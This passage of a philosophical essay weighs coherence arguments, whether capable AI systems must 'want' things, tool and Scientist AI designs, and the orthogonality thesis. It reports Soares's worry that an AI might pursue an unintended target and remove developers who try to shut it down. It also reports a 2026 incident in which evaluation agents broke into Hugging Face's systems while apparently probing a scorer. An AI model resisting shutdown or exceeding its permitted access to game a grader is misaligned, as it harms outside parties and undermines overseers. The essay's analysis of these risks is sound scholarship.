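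The post extends the problem to an agent that treats an apple as equal in value to one dollar and also to two dollars. It will swap a dollar for an apple, the apple for two dollars, and the two dollars for two apples. By its own standards, one apple is then as good as two, and repeating the trades makes one apple as good as four. If everything the agent values can be traded in this way, it is implicitly indifferent between all of it. Such an agent could equally say that it would be better to become more consistent or less consistent.

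People with slightly inconsistent tastes do not seem indifferent to everything, and they often try to make their tastes consistent. AI Impacts lists roughly what would have to be true for an agent to do this. The agent must be able to notice the inconsistency. The likely losses must be big enough to make it worth fixing. The agent must see the loss as a reason to change, and not conclude that losing money is good because each trade was good. And it must be able to change its own preferences. A capable AI might meet all these conditions, but none follows from the pizza example.

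Another participant in these debates worried that an apparent money pump may be a service that the person wants to buy. A man who has just enjoyed a large meal might pay to be hungry again so that he can enjoy another. An observer who saw him pay to go from hungry to full and back might think that someone was cheating him. One reply is that he cares about the pleasure of eating and not about being hungry or full, in which case his preferences are consistent. This is plausible, but it also shows how easily we can make apparently circular behaviour seem consistent by redescribing what the person wants.

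A better defence of consistency appeals to lost time instead of lost money. A commenter proposed treating a preference as something that guides deliberation. Suppose an agent choosing a pizza topping is about to pick mushroom, notices pineapple and switches to it, notices onion and switches again, and then remembers mushroom. It could repeat this cycle forever without deciding. Treating the three toppings as equally good would free it to think about something else. This argument doesn't need a trader who always has the right pizza, and it gives even a solitary agent a reason to avoid circular preferences. It supports consistency within a decision, but it is less clear that it supports a single utility function for everything the agent does.

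### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Shah's main objection is that consistency doesn't restrict behaviour, as his twitching robot illustrated. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he adds that no coherence argument implies that an agent must have preferences or goals at all. A programmer can write an algorithm that chooses actions without rating their consequences, and Shah thinks this is true even if the resulting agent is intelligent. He still thinks a superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. But this is a claim about incentives, and people can look for other efficient designs.

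Grace replies that Shah shows consistency does not logically exclude any behaviour, but that consistency could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others. Grace also argues that an agent isn't necessarily consistent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. Coherence arguments apply to the agent's actual preferences and beliefs, which may conflict with each other even when its behaviour looks consistent.

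Her example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership. It offers to pay $5 a week for a basic membership, then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes that they can't attend. An observer could say the program wanted exactly this sequence of events, or that it likes talking to sales programs. But suppose the program contains just three preferences, for having a membership, for having a better one and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, and its preference for saving money gives it a reason to change.

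Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Similarly, we can learn things about an agent's future behaviour from its inner conflicts that we couldn't learn from its present behaviour.

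She expects that agents that resolve such conflicts will usually become more goal-directed. Consider a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes consistent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as riding a dolphin. It will behave much as before, but less wastefully. A company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans gets less done than one with a single chief executive, even if none of the three is trying to obstruct the others.

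This is a good answer to anyone who takes the twitching robot to show that consistency is irrelevant. It is weaker as support for the original argument, and Grace doesn't claim otherwise. She thinks the pressure exists but does not know how strong it is. People have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make choices that violate the axioms. Her expectation about where agents end up also depends on her assumption that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about fairly ordinary things, such as money or clicks. A forum commenter made explicit a related assumption that the behaviour of highly capable agents will tend to be explained by a *simple* utility function, and not merely by a simple policy. That would be an informative prediction, but as the commenter conceded, the usual coherence arguments don't establish it.

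### Avoiding loss without a complete ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can avoid sure losses without acting as an expected utility maximiser. He focuses on completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Suppose Maya can go on a sailing trip with a good cabin, the same trip with a poor cabin, or a hiking trip. She prefers the good cabin to the poor one, but has no preference between hiking and either sailing trip. She isn't indifferent between hiking and sailing, because if she found hiking exactly as good as sailing with the good cabin, she would have to prefer it to sailing with the poor cabin, and she doesn't. No utility function represents preferences like hers, because it would have to give hiking the same number as both sailing trips, while giving the trip with the good cabin a higher number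 than the trip with the poor one.

These gaps seem to leave her open to a loss:

1. Maya has a ticket for the good cabin. Someone offers her the hiking trip, and since she has no preference between the two, she swaps.
2. Someone offers her the poor cabin. She has no preference between that and hiking, so she swaps again.

Maya has gone from the good cabin to the poor one, which she considers worse. Thornley's solution is a rule against taking any option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, Maya would refuse the poor cabin at the second step, because she gave up the good cabin at the first, and she would keep the hiking trip. She does not prefer the good cabin to hiking, so she would not end up with something worse than she started with. Her preferences would still be incomplete, but the trader could no longer move her from the good cabin to the poor one.

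Maya now behaves as if she preferred hiking to the poor cabin, but only because of what happened earlier, so the rule has not filled the gap in her preferences. If she had started with the hiking ticket and nobody had ever offered her the good cabin, the rule would have let her swap hiking for the poor cabin. Her choices therefore don't fit a utility function over the three trips. They do fit one over whole histories, but so does any behaviour. Completing her preferences might still save Maya effort, since she would no longer have to remember what she had turned down. That would make complete preferences more convenient, which is a weaker claim than the money pump was supposed to establish.

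A commenter in another forum discussion reached a similar conclusion about markets. Traders who each maximise their own expected utility can form a market that nobody can exploit, even though the market as a whole does not maximise any single utility function. According to the commenter, this is possible because the usual arguments assume an agent with no internal state, such as a memory of past trades. Maya's rule relies on such a memory. As few capable systems forget everything between one decision and the next, the assumption seems a poor one for advanced AI. (Some researchers see incomplete preferences as a possible safety feature for AI systems.)

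### Must the function stay the same?

An agent whose choices are consistent today might still want something else tomorrow. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) uses the term "wrapper-mind" for an AI that applies all its abilities to a fixed goal that its own thinking can never change. An earlier post by nostalgebraist, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, asked why people expect advanced AI to be like this. Humans became far more capable than other apes without having a fixed goal of this kind. They can plan and reason across many areas of life, but they use these abilities to pursue goals that change, and they often welcome the change.

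People who expect agents to have fixed goals often point out that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it. nostalgebraist observes that this explains why such a goal would last, but not how the agent would come to have one. One answer in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post uses the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste effort. Each has a reason to restrain the other, or they could agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. An agent whose goals change predictably may be in much the same position. But the argument requires the two versions to be in conflict, and someone who loses interest in stamps and takes up gardening need not be in conflict with their former self.

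According to nostalgebraist, wrapper-minds do not have values as people do, because human values grow with a person's understanding of the world. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of magnetic materials at thirty. A wrapper-mind could come to see that its goal was as confused as an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, and it would still pursue that goal. Its goal is more like a biological drive than a value, except that people can reflect on their drives and resist them.

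This suggests another way a human preference could involve more than pursuit, since people can revise what they want as they learn. But preferences in general don't seem to need to be revisable. A man who unshakeably prefers his home town to every other place still has a preference. An agent could also have a goal that left room for learning. One commenter imagined a paperclip maximiser that has to find out from people what a paperclip is. It might learn that paperclips are for holding paper together, and conclude that it needs to keep people and paper in existence. The commenter wasn't sure whether this counted as a wrapper-mind.

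Other replies questioned whether the distinction would last. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, agreed that human values do not work like a wrapper-mind's goal, but expected AIs without fixed goals to build wrapper-minds eventually, because wrapper-minds would be the most efficient at achieving things. Another commenter thought that a mature civilisation might act like a wrapper-mind from the outside while consisting of many individuals who had bargained with each other. The commenter compared this to classical physics, where one can describe the same motion step by step with Newton's laws or as the path that satisfies a condition on the whole journey. Similarly, a single utility function might describe the civilisation correctly without being anybody's goal.

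Shard theory, developed by the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, is an account of how values could depend on context. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened, and it becomes more active in situations like those where the rewards came. Turner applies this to an example from nostalgebraist about parents who say they love their child unconditionally. If they learned of a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's, they might realise that they wouldn't love the person who resulted. Turner would say that they had found a more accurate description of a love that had always depended on context, not that their values had changed.

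A forum essay expresses this idea as a utility function that takes both an outcome and a context, so it may rank the same outcomes differently in different contexts. An ordinary utility function is the special case in which the context makes no difference. The essay pictures an agent as a field of arrows, one for each state of the world, showing which way the agent pushes from that state. If one fixed function sets all the arrows, they point uphill on a single landscape, and following them never leads back to the starting point. If context also matters, the arrows can form a loop, as the diner's tastes did.

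The essay also argues that trained AI systems are unlikely to have fixed utility functions, because far more of the possible functions vary with context. For example, there are 8 ways to label each of three outcomes good or bad. If the labels can differ between four contexts, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways, and only 8 of them ignore the context. With realistic numbers of outcomes and contexts, the share of fixed functions would be practically zero. But this count is little evidence about what training produces. Almost all possible ways of assigning moves to chess positions are terrible, and training still finds good ones. The essay's other reasons, including the difficulty of training a system to want the same thing in every situation it might meet, seem more promising.

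Values that depend on context need not be inconsistent. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. The creature has no obvious reason of its own to change, because a red ball on Tuesday can count as a different thing from a red ball on Wednesday. Any contextual utility function can be made fixed in this way, by including the context in the outcome. If the creature is an AI, its owner may be less content with it. Suppose she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they have spent $2 more than they needed to. The disagreement is over whether a capable agent must have a fixed utility function that is simple enough to predict what the agent will do in new situations, and human beings are some evidence that it need not.

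### What a successful argument would show

Even if all these objections fail, coherence arguments would show only that any sufficiently capable agent with preferences must act as if it maximised one simple, fixed utility function. That would tell us a good deal about how such agents behave, but the arguments assume preferences from the start. The diner's story, for example, begins by supposing that she prefers onion to pineapple. AI Impacts notes that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their choices might thwart, and Grace accepts that they don't obviously apply to something that merely tends to behave in certain ways.

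If "prefers" just means "pays to swap", the argument would show that a capable agent's swaps form a consistent pattern, but the chess engine Stockfish could meet that condition. If "prefers" means "regards as better", the argument would show that anything which regards some outcomes as better than others has a reason to do so consistently. It could not show that a given machine regards anything as better, because it assumes this from the start. Inconsistency is also not a sign that preferences are missing. People's preferences often conflict, and the conflicts trouble them because they care about both sides.

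An agent can also become consistent because of someone else's preferences. Suppose a restaurant's ordering program keeps switching between three cheese suppliers and pays a one-cent fee each time. After three switches, it is back with the first supplier and has spent three cents. The program need not mind this, but the owner does, because the money was hers, and she pays someone to fix it. Grace allows for this kind of pressure when she notes that an AI's makers may want it to be consistent for their own reasons. The repaired program's choices fit a utility function, even though only the owner needed to have a preference for this to happen.

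## Whether hard tasks can be done without wanting anything

Nate Soares argues that any system able to do difficult work will behave as though it wanted something. His argument starts from the difficulty of the work, whereas coherence arguments start from an agent that already has preferences. If he is right, intelligence without goals may be conceivable and yet never exist in a machine that can run a large project.

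### Soares's argument

By 2023 some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, answered that the models were also poor at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. His reasoning runs as follows:

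1. A long task in the real world meets obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that drifts to a new target at each obstacle will miss the one it started with, so reliable success requires returning to the same target again and again.
3. Returning to a target in this way is wanting it "in the behaviorist sense".

The second step matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a system loses its target at one obstacle in ten. After three obstacles it still has its target 73% of the time (0.9³), but after twenty only 12% (0.9²⁰).

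Soares explains the third step with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, even if they didn't know what was going on inside it. Soares likewise doesn't claim that an AI's internal states resemble human desire.

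He also admits that the point seems almost tautological to him. Given his definition, the answer depends on whether a system could finish long tasks without returning to a target of its own.

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained the AI to pursue. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that they had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. An AI might similarly pursue a mix of things that happened to go with success in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, they would be in its way, and it would be very good at removing obstacles.

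One commenter on Soares's post doubted that wants generally defend themselves like this. A pie business forms when pies are profitable and closes without resistance when they are not, and many human wants seem to come and go the same way. Another commenter replied that the owner closes the business because she still wants money or status, and those wants do persist.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, summarized Soares's point in a review of the post. Language models don't try hard to accomplish long projects by themselves, which relieves people worried about AI but disappoints investors, who pay engineers to change it. Byrnes thought this was correct but obvious, and that it didn't show that disaster is inevitable, because an AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and the second want could win when they conflict.

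### A want set by a prompt

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system may be good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. He proposed asking the same system about Y. If it answers just as well, it may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which results. For example, a program could tell a factory owner how to double her output and tell her rival how to put her out of business without wanting either outcome.

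Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that language models do want things when they have a suitable prompt and a surrounding program that lets them act repeatedly. He thought that wanting was a matter of degree and that future systems would have more of it. He said that an AI that wanted whatever its prompt specified would be very safe but would still want something.

Christiano and Kokotajlo largely agree about how such a system behaves. Both accept that a prompted model can keep adjusting its plans when it meets obstacles. Kokotajlo also grants that the models then available showed preferences that stayed coherent over time only when a prompt or program set them up to do so.

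Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree about what follows from calling this behaviour wanting. Christiano thinks arguments about AI risk depend on a want that people can neither control nor test for. A system doesn't have a want of that kind if a user can change what it pursues by typing a different request. He thinks someone who moves from "it completes long tasks" to "it wants something" to "it will undermine our safety tests" has changed the meaning of "want" partway through. Kokotajlo would first ask whether ability at long tasks brings wants with it, and then whether people will be able to see and control them. He doubted that they would stay so easy to control if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

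There is also a factual dispute. Christiano expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but sees no compelling reason to connect this with long tasks in particular. He argues that a system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it. Kokotajlo thought this sounded like a stronger version of Soares's position.

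Soares says that a chess engine that wins however its opponent moves wants something in a limited sense. A commenter replied that the engine does nothing if someone turns over the board, because it doesn't register that a game is going on in the world. The commenter argued that either the engine wants to win, in which case we can't use an AI's wants to predict how it will act outside its game, or it doesn't, in which case an AI can plan many moves ahead without wanting anything. The first half of this argument goes a little too far, since Soares's definition does imply that the engine will deal with any legal move. But a system that overcomes one kind of obstacle won't necessarily overcome every other kind.

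Another participant observed that a person can work out how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this person still wants something, such as to answer the question, and presumably has further goals that answering serves. Soares agrees that a system can plan for an outcome it doesn't want, but he claims that it can't do hard enough planning while wanting nothing at all. Examples of people making plans don't refute this claim, because people always want something.

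### Asking again at every step

In an earlier comment quoted in the thread, Soares argued that a planner that wanted nothing could not handle hard tasks by writing out a full plan for someone else to follow, because the plan would be too big. If a biologist plans ten experiments with four possible results each, there are 4¹⁰, or more than a million, possible sequences of results, and the plan would need a next step for each. Some results would also force the biologist to rethink the theory, and the planner would have to do that rethinking in advance, even for results that never occur. Soares concluded that a useful plan would either include a reasoner that responds to events as they happen or require someone to keep feeding results back to the planner. He thought people would then have to make sure that this reasoner or planner had the right aims, whatever they called it.

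Another participant asked why it would matter if people simply asked the question again after each experiment. The planner would answer "What should we do now?" ten times, and might want nothing beyond giving a good answer each time. Developers could train an AI this way on a six-month project by having a human reviewer look at one hour of its work at a time and rate how promising the actions seem. Training would then reward actions that look good to the reviewer rather than the project's eventual success. This might be safer, though possibly less effective.

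Companies finish projects that last longer than most of their employees stay, and few of those employees may care about the outcome. This is a good reply to the claim that every part of a successful system must want the final result. But someone in the discussion pointed out that the employees do want to satisfy their managers, who want to satisfy theirs. So the example is better evidence that long projects can succeed without long-range wants in each part than that they can succeed without any wants.

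The answer also depends on which system is meant. A language model and a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step can together pursue a target that the model alone does not. A commenter compared the model to a calculator, which remains a tool even if it is part of a larger machine that pursues a goal. Soares's argument applies to the combined system, so it would not show that the most intelligent part of that system wants anything.

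### Tools, oracles and Scientist AI

Several people have proposed building AI that calculates which action is best but doesn't take it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries it out, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely results and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a route and leaves the driving to the user.

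The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which is mostly about competition and learning, despite its title. Gwern argued that companies that let their AIs act will have an advantage, because a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step. Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

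The point about competition, like Shah's expectation that goal-directed systems will be efficient, concerns what people will build. The point about intelligence is more relevant here because it suggests that thinking well partly means choosing what to think about. Still, a system could choose its next calculation to make its answer more accurate without having any aim for what the user does with the answer. On Soares's definition, it might want accuracy, but that does not mean it would want a fusion reactor.

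In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could design a fusion plant, say where to get the materials and explain how to manage the project without wanting anything. An oracle can't change its training data to suit its purposes, so the commenter saw no reason for training to give it a habit of steering the world. Another commenter was less reassured, because an oracle designing a working plant would have to foresee obstacles at least as well as an agent, which can wait and see what goes wrong. The oracle might therefore do the same kind of thinking as an agent inside a simulation. This commenter thought behaviourist wanting was the wrong thing to worry about, because it depends on how an AI is connected to the world and may reveal little about how it thinks.

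*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a more detailed design called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting on it. It would have two parts that learn separately. The world model learns theories from data and weights them by how probable they are. The inference machine uses the weighted theories to give the probability of each possible answer to a question, and could in principle learn to do this entirely from data that the world model simulates.

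Suppose someone asks whether a paperclip press will jam this week. The world model gives a weight of 0.7 to the theory that damp wire causes jams and 0.3 to the theory that a part is wearing out. The first theory predicts a 20% chance of a jam and the second 60%:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32

The answer is 32% whether the person asking hopes or fears that the press will jam. The calculation doesn't rank one outcome above the other, so it is a much clearer case of intelligence without a goal than a machine that pursues a target indifferently.

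Scientist AI could also check other AIs' plans by estimating what a proposed action would do, as *AI and World Models* (2026) explains. The combined system would then include an agent, though the part that judged the risks would not be one. *AI and World Models* still describes Scientist AI as a proposal, and notes that Bengio has not explicitly defined how much of the world its model should cover. To predict whether a plan would harm people, it might need to model their minds and societies as well as the laws of physics. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that the model-based approach leads the field in games and simulations, where developers can supply the world model, but Scientist AI would have to learn its own. The proposal therefore describes how a capable system without goals might work, but does not yet show that one could do the tasks Soares has in mind.

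### The monk

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has beliefs but is indifferent between all outcomes. Looking across a valley, he is confident that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. They use him to argue against theories that define how strongly someone believes something by how they would bet on it. The monk doesn't care whether he wins, so his bets wouldn't show how confident he is, yet he still seems more confident of some things than of others. His utility function would give every outcome the same number, and only a function like that ranks no outcome above another.

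Philosophers who define beliefs by the actions they produce when combined with desires can deny that the monk has any beliefs. The example will mostly persuade people who think of a belief as a representation of how things are. The monk also needs little intelligence to recognise a mountain. Proving a theorem would take hours of attention, and a man who is indifferent to everything has no reason to keep his mind on it or even to answer a visitor's question.

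### People who think when prompted

Neurologists have met patients who resemble the monk in some respects. According to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, Dominique Laplane, a doctor in Paris, first described their condition in 1981. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reports on three people who became strikingly inert after poisoning damaged their brains. They had little or no trouble moving, their intellect was normal, and the inertia lifted when someone stimulated them. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These deep structures contribute to movement and motivation.

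People with auto-activation deficit can't start thoughts or actions by themselves, but respond relatively well to outside prompts. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reports that these patients often say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois) distinguishes the condition from apathy caused by difficulty making plans.

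Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed one patient, LD, for three years. He was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. After he woke from a 15-day coma, he spoke and began activities only when someone prompted him. He could speak louder for a while if asked. When doctors asked about his feelings, he said he had none but might have some in an exceptionally intense situation.

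The table gives some of his test results, with the average for healthy people and the usual spread around it.

| Test | Healthy people | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (completing visual patterns) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 ± 5 | 15 | 13 |
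| Words recalled with and without cues | 46 ± 2 | 40 | 40 |

At 15 months, LD scored almost exactly average on reasoning about patterns. By 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%, and he was choosing films and going shopping on his own, but his reasoning score had not risen. If reasoning depended closely on drive, we would expect the two to recover together. Riveros and colleagues also cite a patient with damage to a different part of the basal ganglia who lost motivation but had no problems with planning and control, and another who had problems with planning and control but kept their motivation.

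However, LD had trouble with planning, sorting and memory, and even after his drive returned he relied on other people for complex activities. Each time he was tested, an examiner gave him the task, the materials and a reason to continue. At four months he had so little initiative that the examiners could not finish the tests. His average pattern score shows that a person can reason well about a problem someone gives him while starting almost nothing himself, but it doesn't show that he could have completed a long project.

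Such patients may still have preferences even when nothing prompts them to act, since Laplane and Dubois say that outside stimulation can restore normal responses, including emotional ones. LD's case separates reasoning from initiative more clearly than from preference. In that respect he is more like a language model that hasn't been prompted than like the monk.

### Longer tasks since 2023

Soares's argument began from the fact that AI systems were bad at long tasks, but they have since improved a good deal. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May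 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

These numbers measure whether models succeed, not whether they want anything. They also count hours of human work, while Soares's argument is about surprises, and a long task may contain few of them. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* comes closer to testing his second step. It hypothesizes that abilities such as persistence and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and measures them with small artificial tests. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of software problems. Soares would expect this, but the results are preliminary, and stronger models tend to do better on most tests. The correlation can't show that adaptability produced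 the success, or that the models had any target besides the one in their instructions.

In 2023 a commenter on Soares's post tried to make the dispute testable. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AIs would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop, and thought they could probably do so without pursuing goals across different situations. Someone replied that the forecast left out the difficult part, which was how to tell whether such an AI was still just a tool.

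Evidence that agents go beyond their instructions is more informative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the following month and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident counts against the idea that a prompt always limits what an agent pursues, and it supports Soares's claim that a capable system's target may differ from the one people gave it. It fits Christiano's view at least as well, since he expected systems to want reward or something close to it. One incident can't show whether the agents would have kept pursuing anything after the evaluation ended.

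## Whether any goal can be joined to any level of intelligence

Soares expects a system that can do hard tasks to have some target, though perhaps not the one its developers intended. The orthogonality thesis concerns how strange that target could be. If it is true, a machine could run laboratories and companies better than any human, solely to make more paperclips.

### Bostrom's thesis and its limits

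In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and terminal goals on the other. His thesis is that more or less every point represents a possible agent. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an agent can be intelligent in his sense and still aim at something absurd.

Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still plan superbly, scheduling every painful appointment for a Tuesday.

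Bostrom added several qualifications. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal. To have a goal at all, a system may need to connect it to how it makes decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claimed only that the combinations are logically possible, not that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system the goal they chose.

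Bostrom called these constraints weak, but Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, thought at least two of them were strong, including the limit on what a simple agent can aim for. That limit excludes a great many combinations, but only ones that pair little intelligence with an elaborate goal. It doesn't exclude the paperclip maximiser, which has great intelligence and a simple goal.

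The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, though Bostrom did not rely on that view. Even if anyone who fully grasps a moral truth feels moved by it, an AI could still have some stronger desire, or it could be excellent at planning and lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral truths.

### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis. He argued that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not remain efficient. He therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excluded goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any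 other terminal goal.

Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward maximiser. If we tie the reward to any measurable goal, AIXI will pursue that goal as well as anything could. No real computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined a similar super-agent designing a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If the super-agent can succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

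Anyone who denies the narrower thesis must say that, for some goal G, neither the super-agent nor a human society with a million years, vast resources and every reason to succeed could build an efficient machine with that goal. They must also say that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong adds that they must believe a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G by its own efforts, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

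These consequences don't prove the thesis. Someone who thinks that G and high intelligence are incompatible will expect the super-agent to fail, just as it would fail to design a square circle. But they would have to explain why the two are incompatible, and nothing about paperclips suggests that they are. In the forum version, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says the paper succeeds if it makes people who believe a smart enough AI would work out the right morality argue for that view instead of assuming it.

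### Making paperclips for pay

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on a website about AI alignment, supports the thesis with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. An agent could therefore do the same thinking without being paid, because paperclips were its goal.

The weak form of the thesis is that an agent could combine any goal with any level of intelligence. The strong form is that building an agent to pursue a goal is no harder than the goal itself requires, so the only difficulty in building a paperclip maximiser is that of making paperclips. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are impossible even for an agent that is paid to pursue them. The strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to keep it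 from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that blind spot also made it worse at science.

The paid workers don't want paperclips for their own sake, but they do want the money, so the story doesn't by itself show that their skill would survive if nobody wanted anything. Arbital answers that a paperclip maximiser needs to consider only factual questions about how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would produce many. It could take a person apart for the atoms without disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it would not be computing anything about value.

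This comes very close to saying that a system can pursue a goal without preferring it. However, a program that answered both questions and printed the answers would be an oracle. A maximiser has a goal because it also carries out the policy it finds. Arbital offers a second, simpler picture, in which a maximiser ranks options by which "makes more paperclips", as humans rank them by which is "better". As with Hausman's account of preference, we then have to ask whether computing a score amounts to evaluating anything.

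The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle that problem, because it requires only that something in the system determines what it pursues. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. Bostrom even allows for a highly intelligent system with nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires.

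### When the concept of a paperclip breaks

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that minds have a separate place for goals. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view that all goals converge as intelligence grows. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making every agent's goals the same.

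Taylor reads the strong form as a claim about the length of a program:

length of the agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

This would be wrong if a goal could reuse some of the machinery the agent thinks with. Some combinations of goal and intelligence would then be shorter than the sum of their separate lengths, and so more natural than others.

Her most concrete argument is that we state goals in terms of what we think exists, and learning changes what we think exists. Suppose the factory controller starts with a picture of the world as a collection of objects, some of which are paperclips, and gets a point for each one. It then learns physics and comes to picture the world as arrangements of atoms, none of them labelled "paperclip". To keep its goal, it needs a translation T from arrangements of atoms back to objects:

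value of an arrangement = points for the paperclips in T(arrangement)

Every clip the factory has made so far weighs one gram and can hold paper, so many translations fit all the past cases. They come apart when the controller plans what to do with ten kilograms of steel:

- If a paperclip must have the usual shape and size, it can make 10,000.
- If only the shape matters, it can make clips that weigh a millionth of a gram, and get 10 billion.
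- If a paperclip only counts while it is holding paper, steel is not enough, and the controller must find paper too.

The old goal cannot be used to choose between these translations, because in each situation the controller had met, they all gave the same score. Learning more physics will not help either, since physics describes the arrangements but does not determine which ones to count. What the controller pursues next depends on how it happens to extend the concept. Taylor thinks human values face the same problem, because evolution gave people concerns such as food and acceptance long before anyone knew physics. She knows of no satisfactory way to choose the translation, but says she would change her mind if someone found one.

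The example is a good reason to doubt that an agent's goal stays the same while everything else in its mind improves. It is less of an objection to the weak form of orthogonality, because each of the three resulting controllers is a possible agent. A programmer could also define paperclips in terms of atoms from the start. The definition would be long, but Arbital would classify this as a difficulty with the goal.

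Taylor also argues that a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in values. Suppose coated wire yields 60 clips in any week, while plain wire yields 20 in a damp week and 90 in a dry one. One controller assigns equal probability to damp and dry weeks and one point to every clip. Another assigns damp weeks twice the probability of dry ones, but gives a clip half a point if it is made in a damp week and one point if it is made in a dry week. Coated wire has the higher expected score for both controllers, so both choose it.

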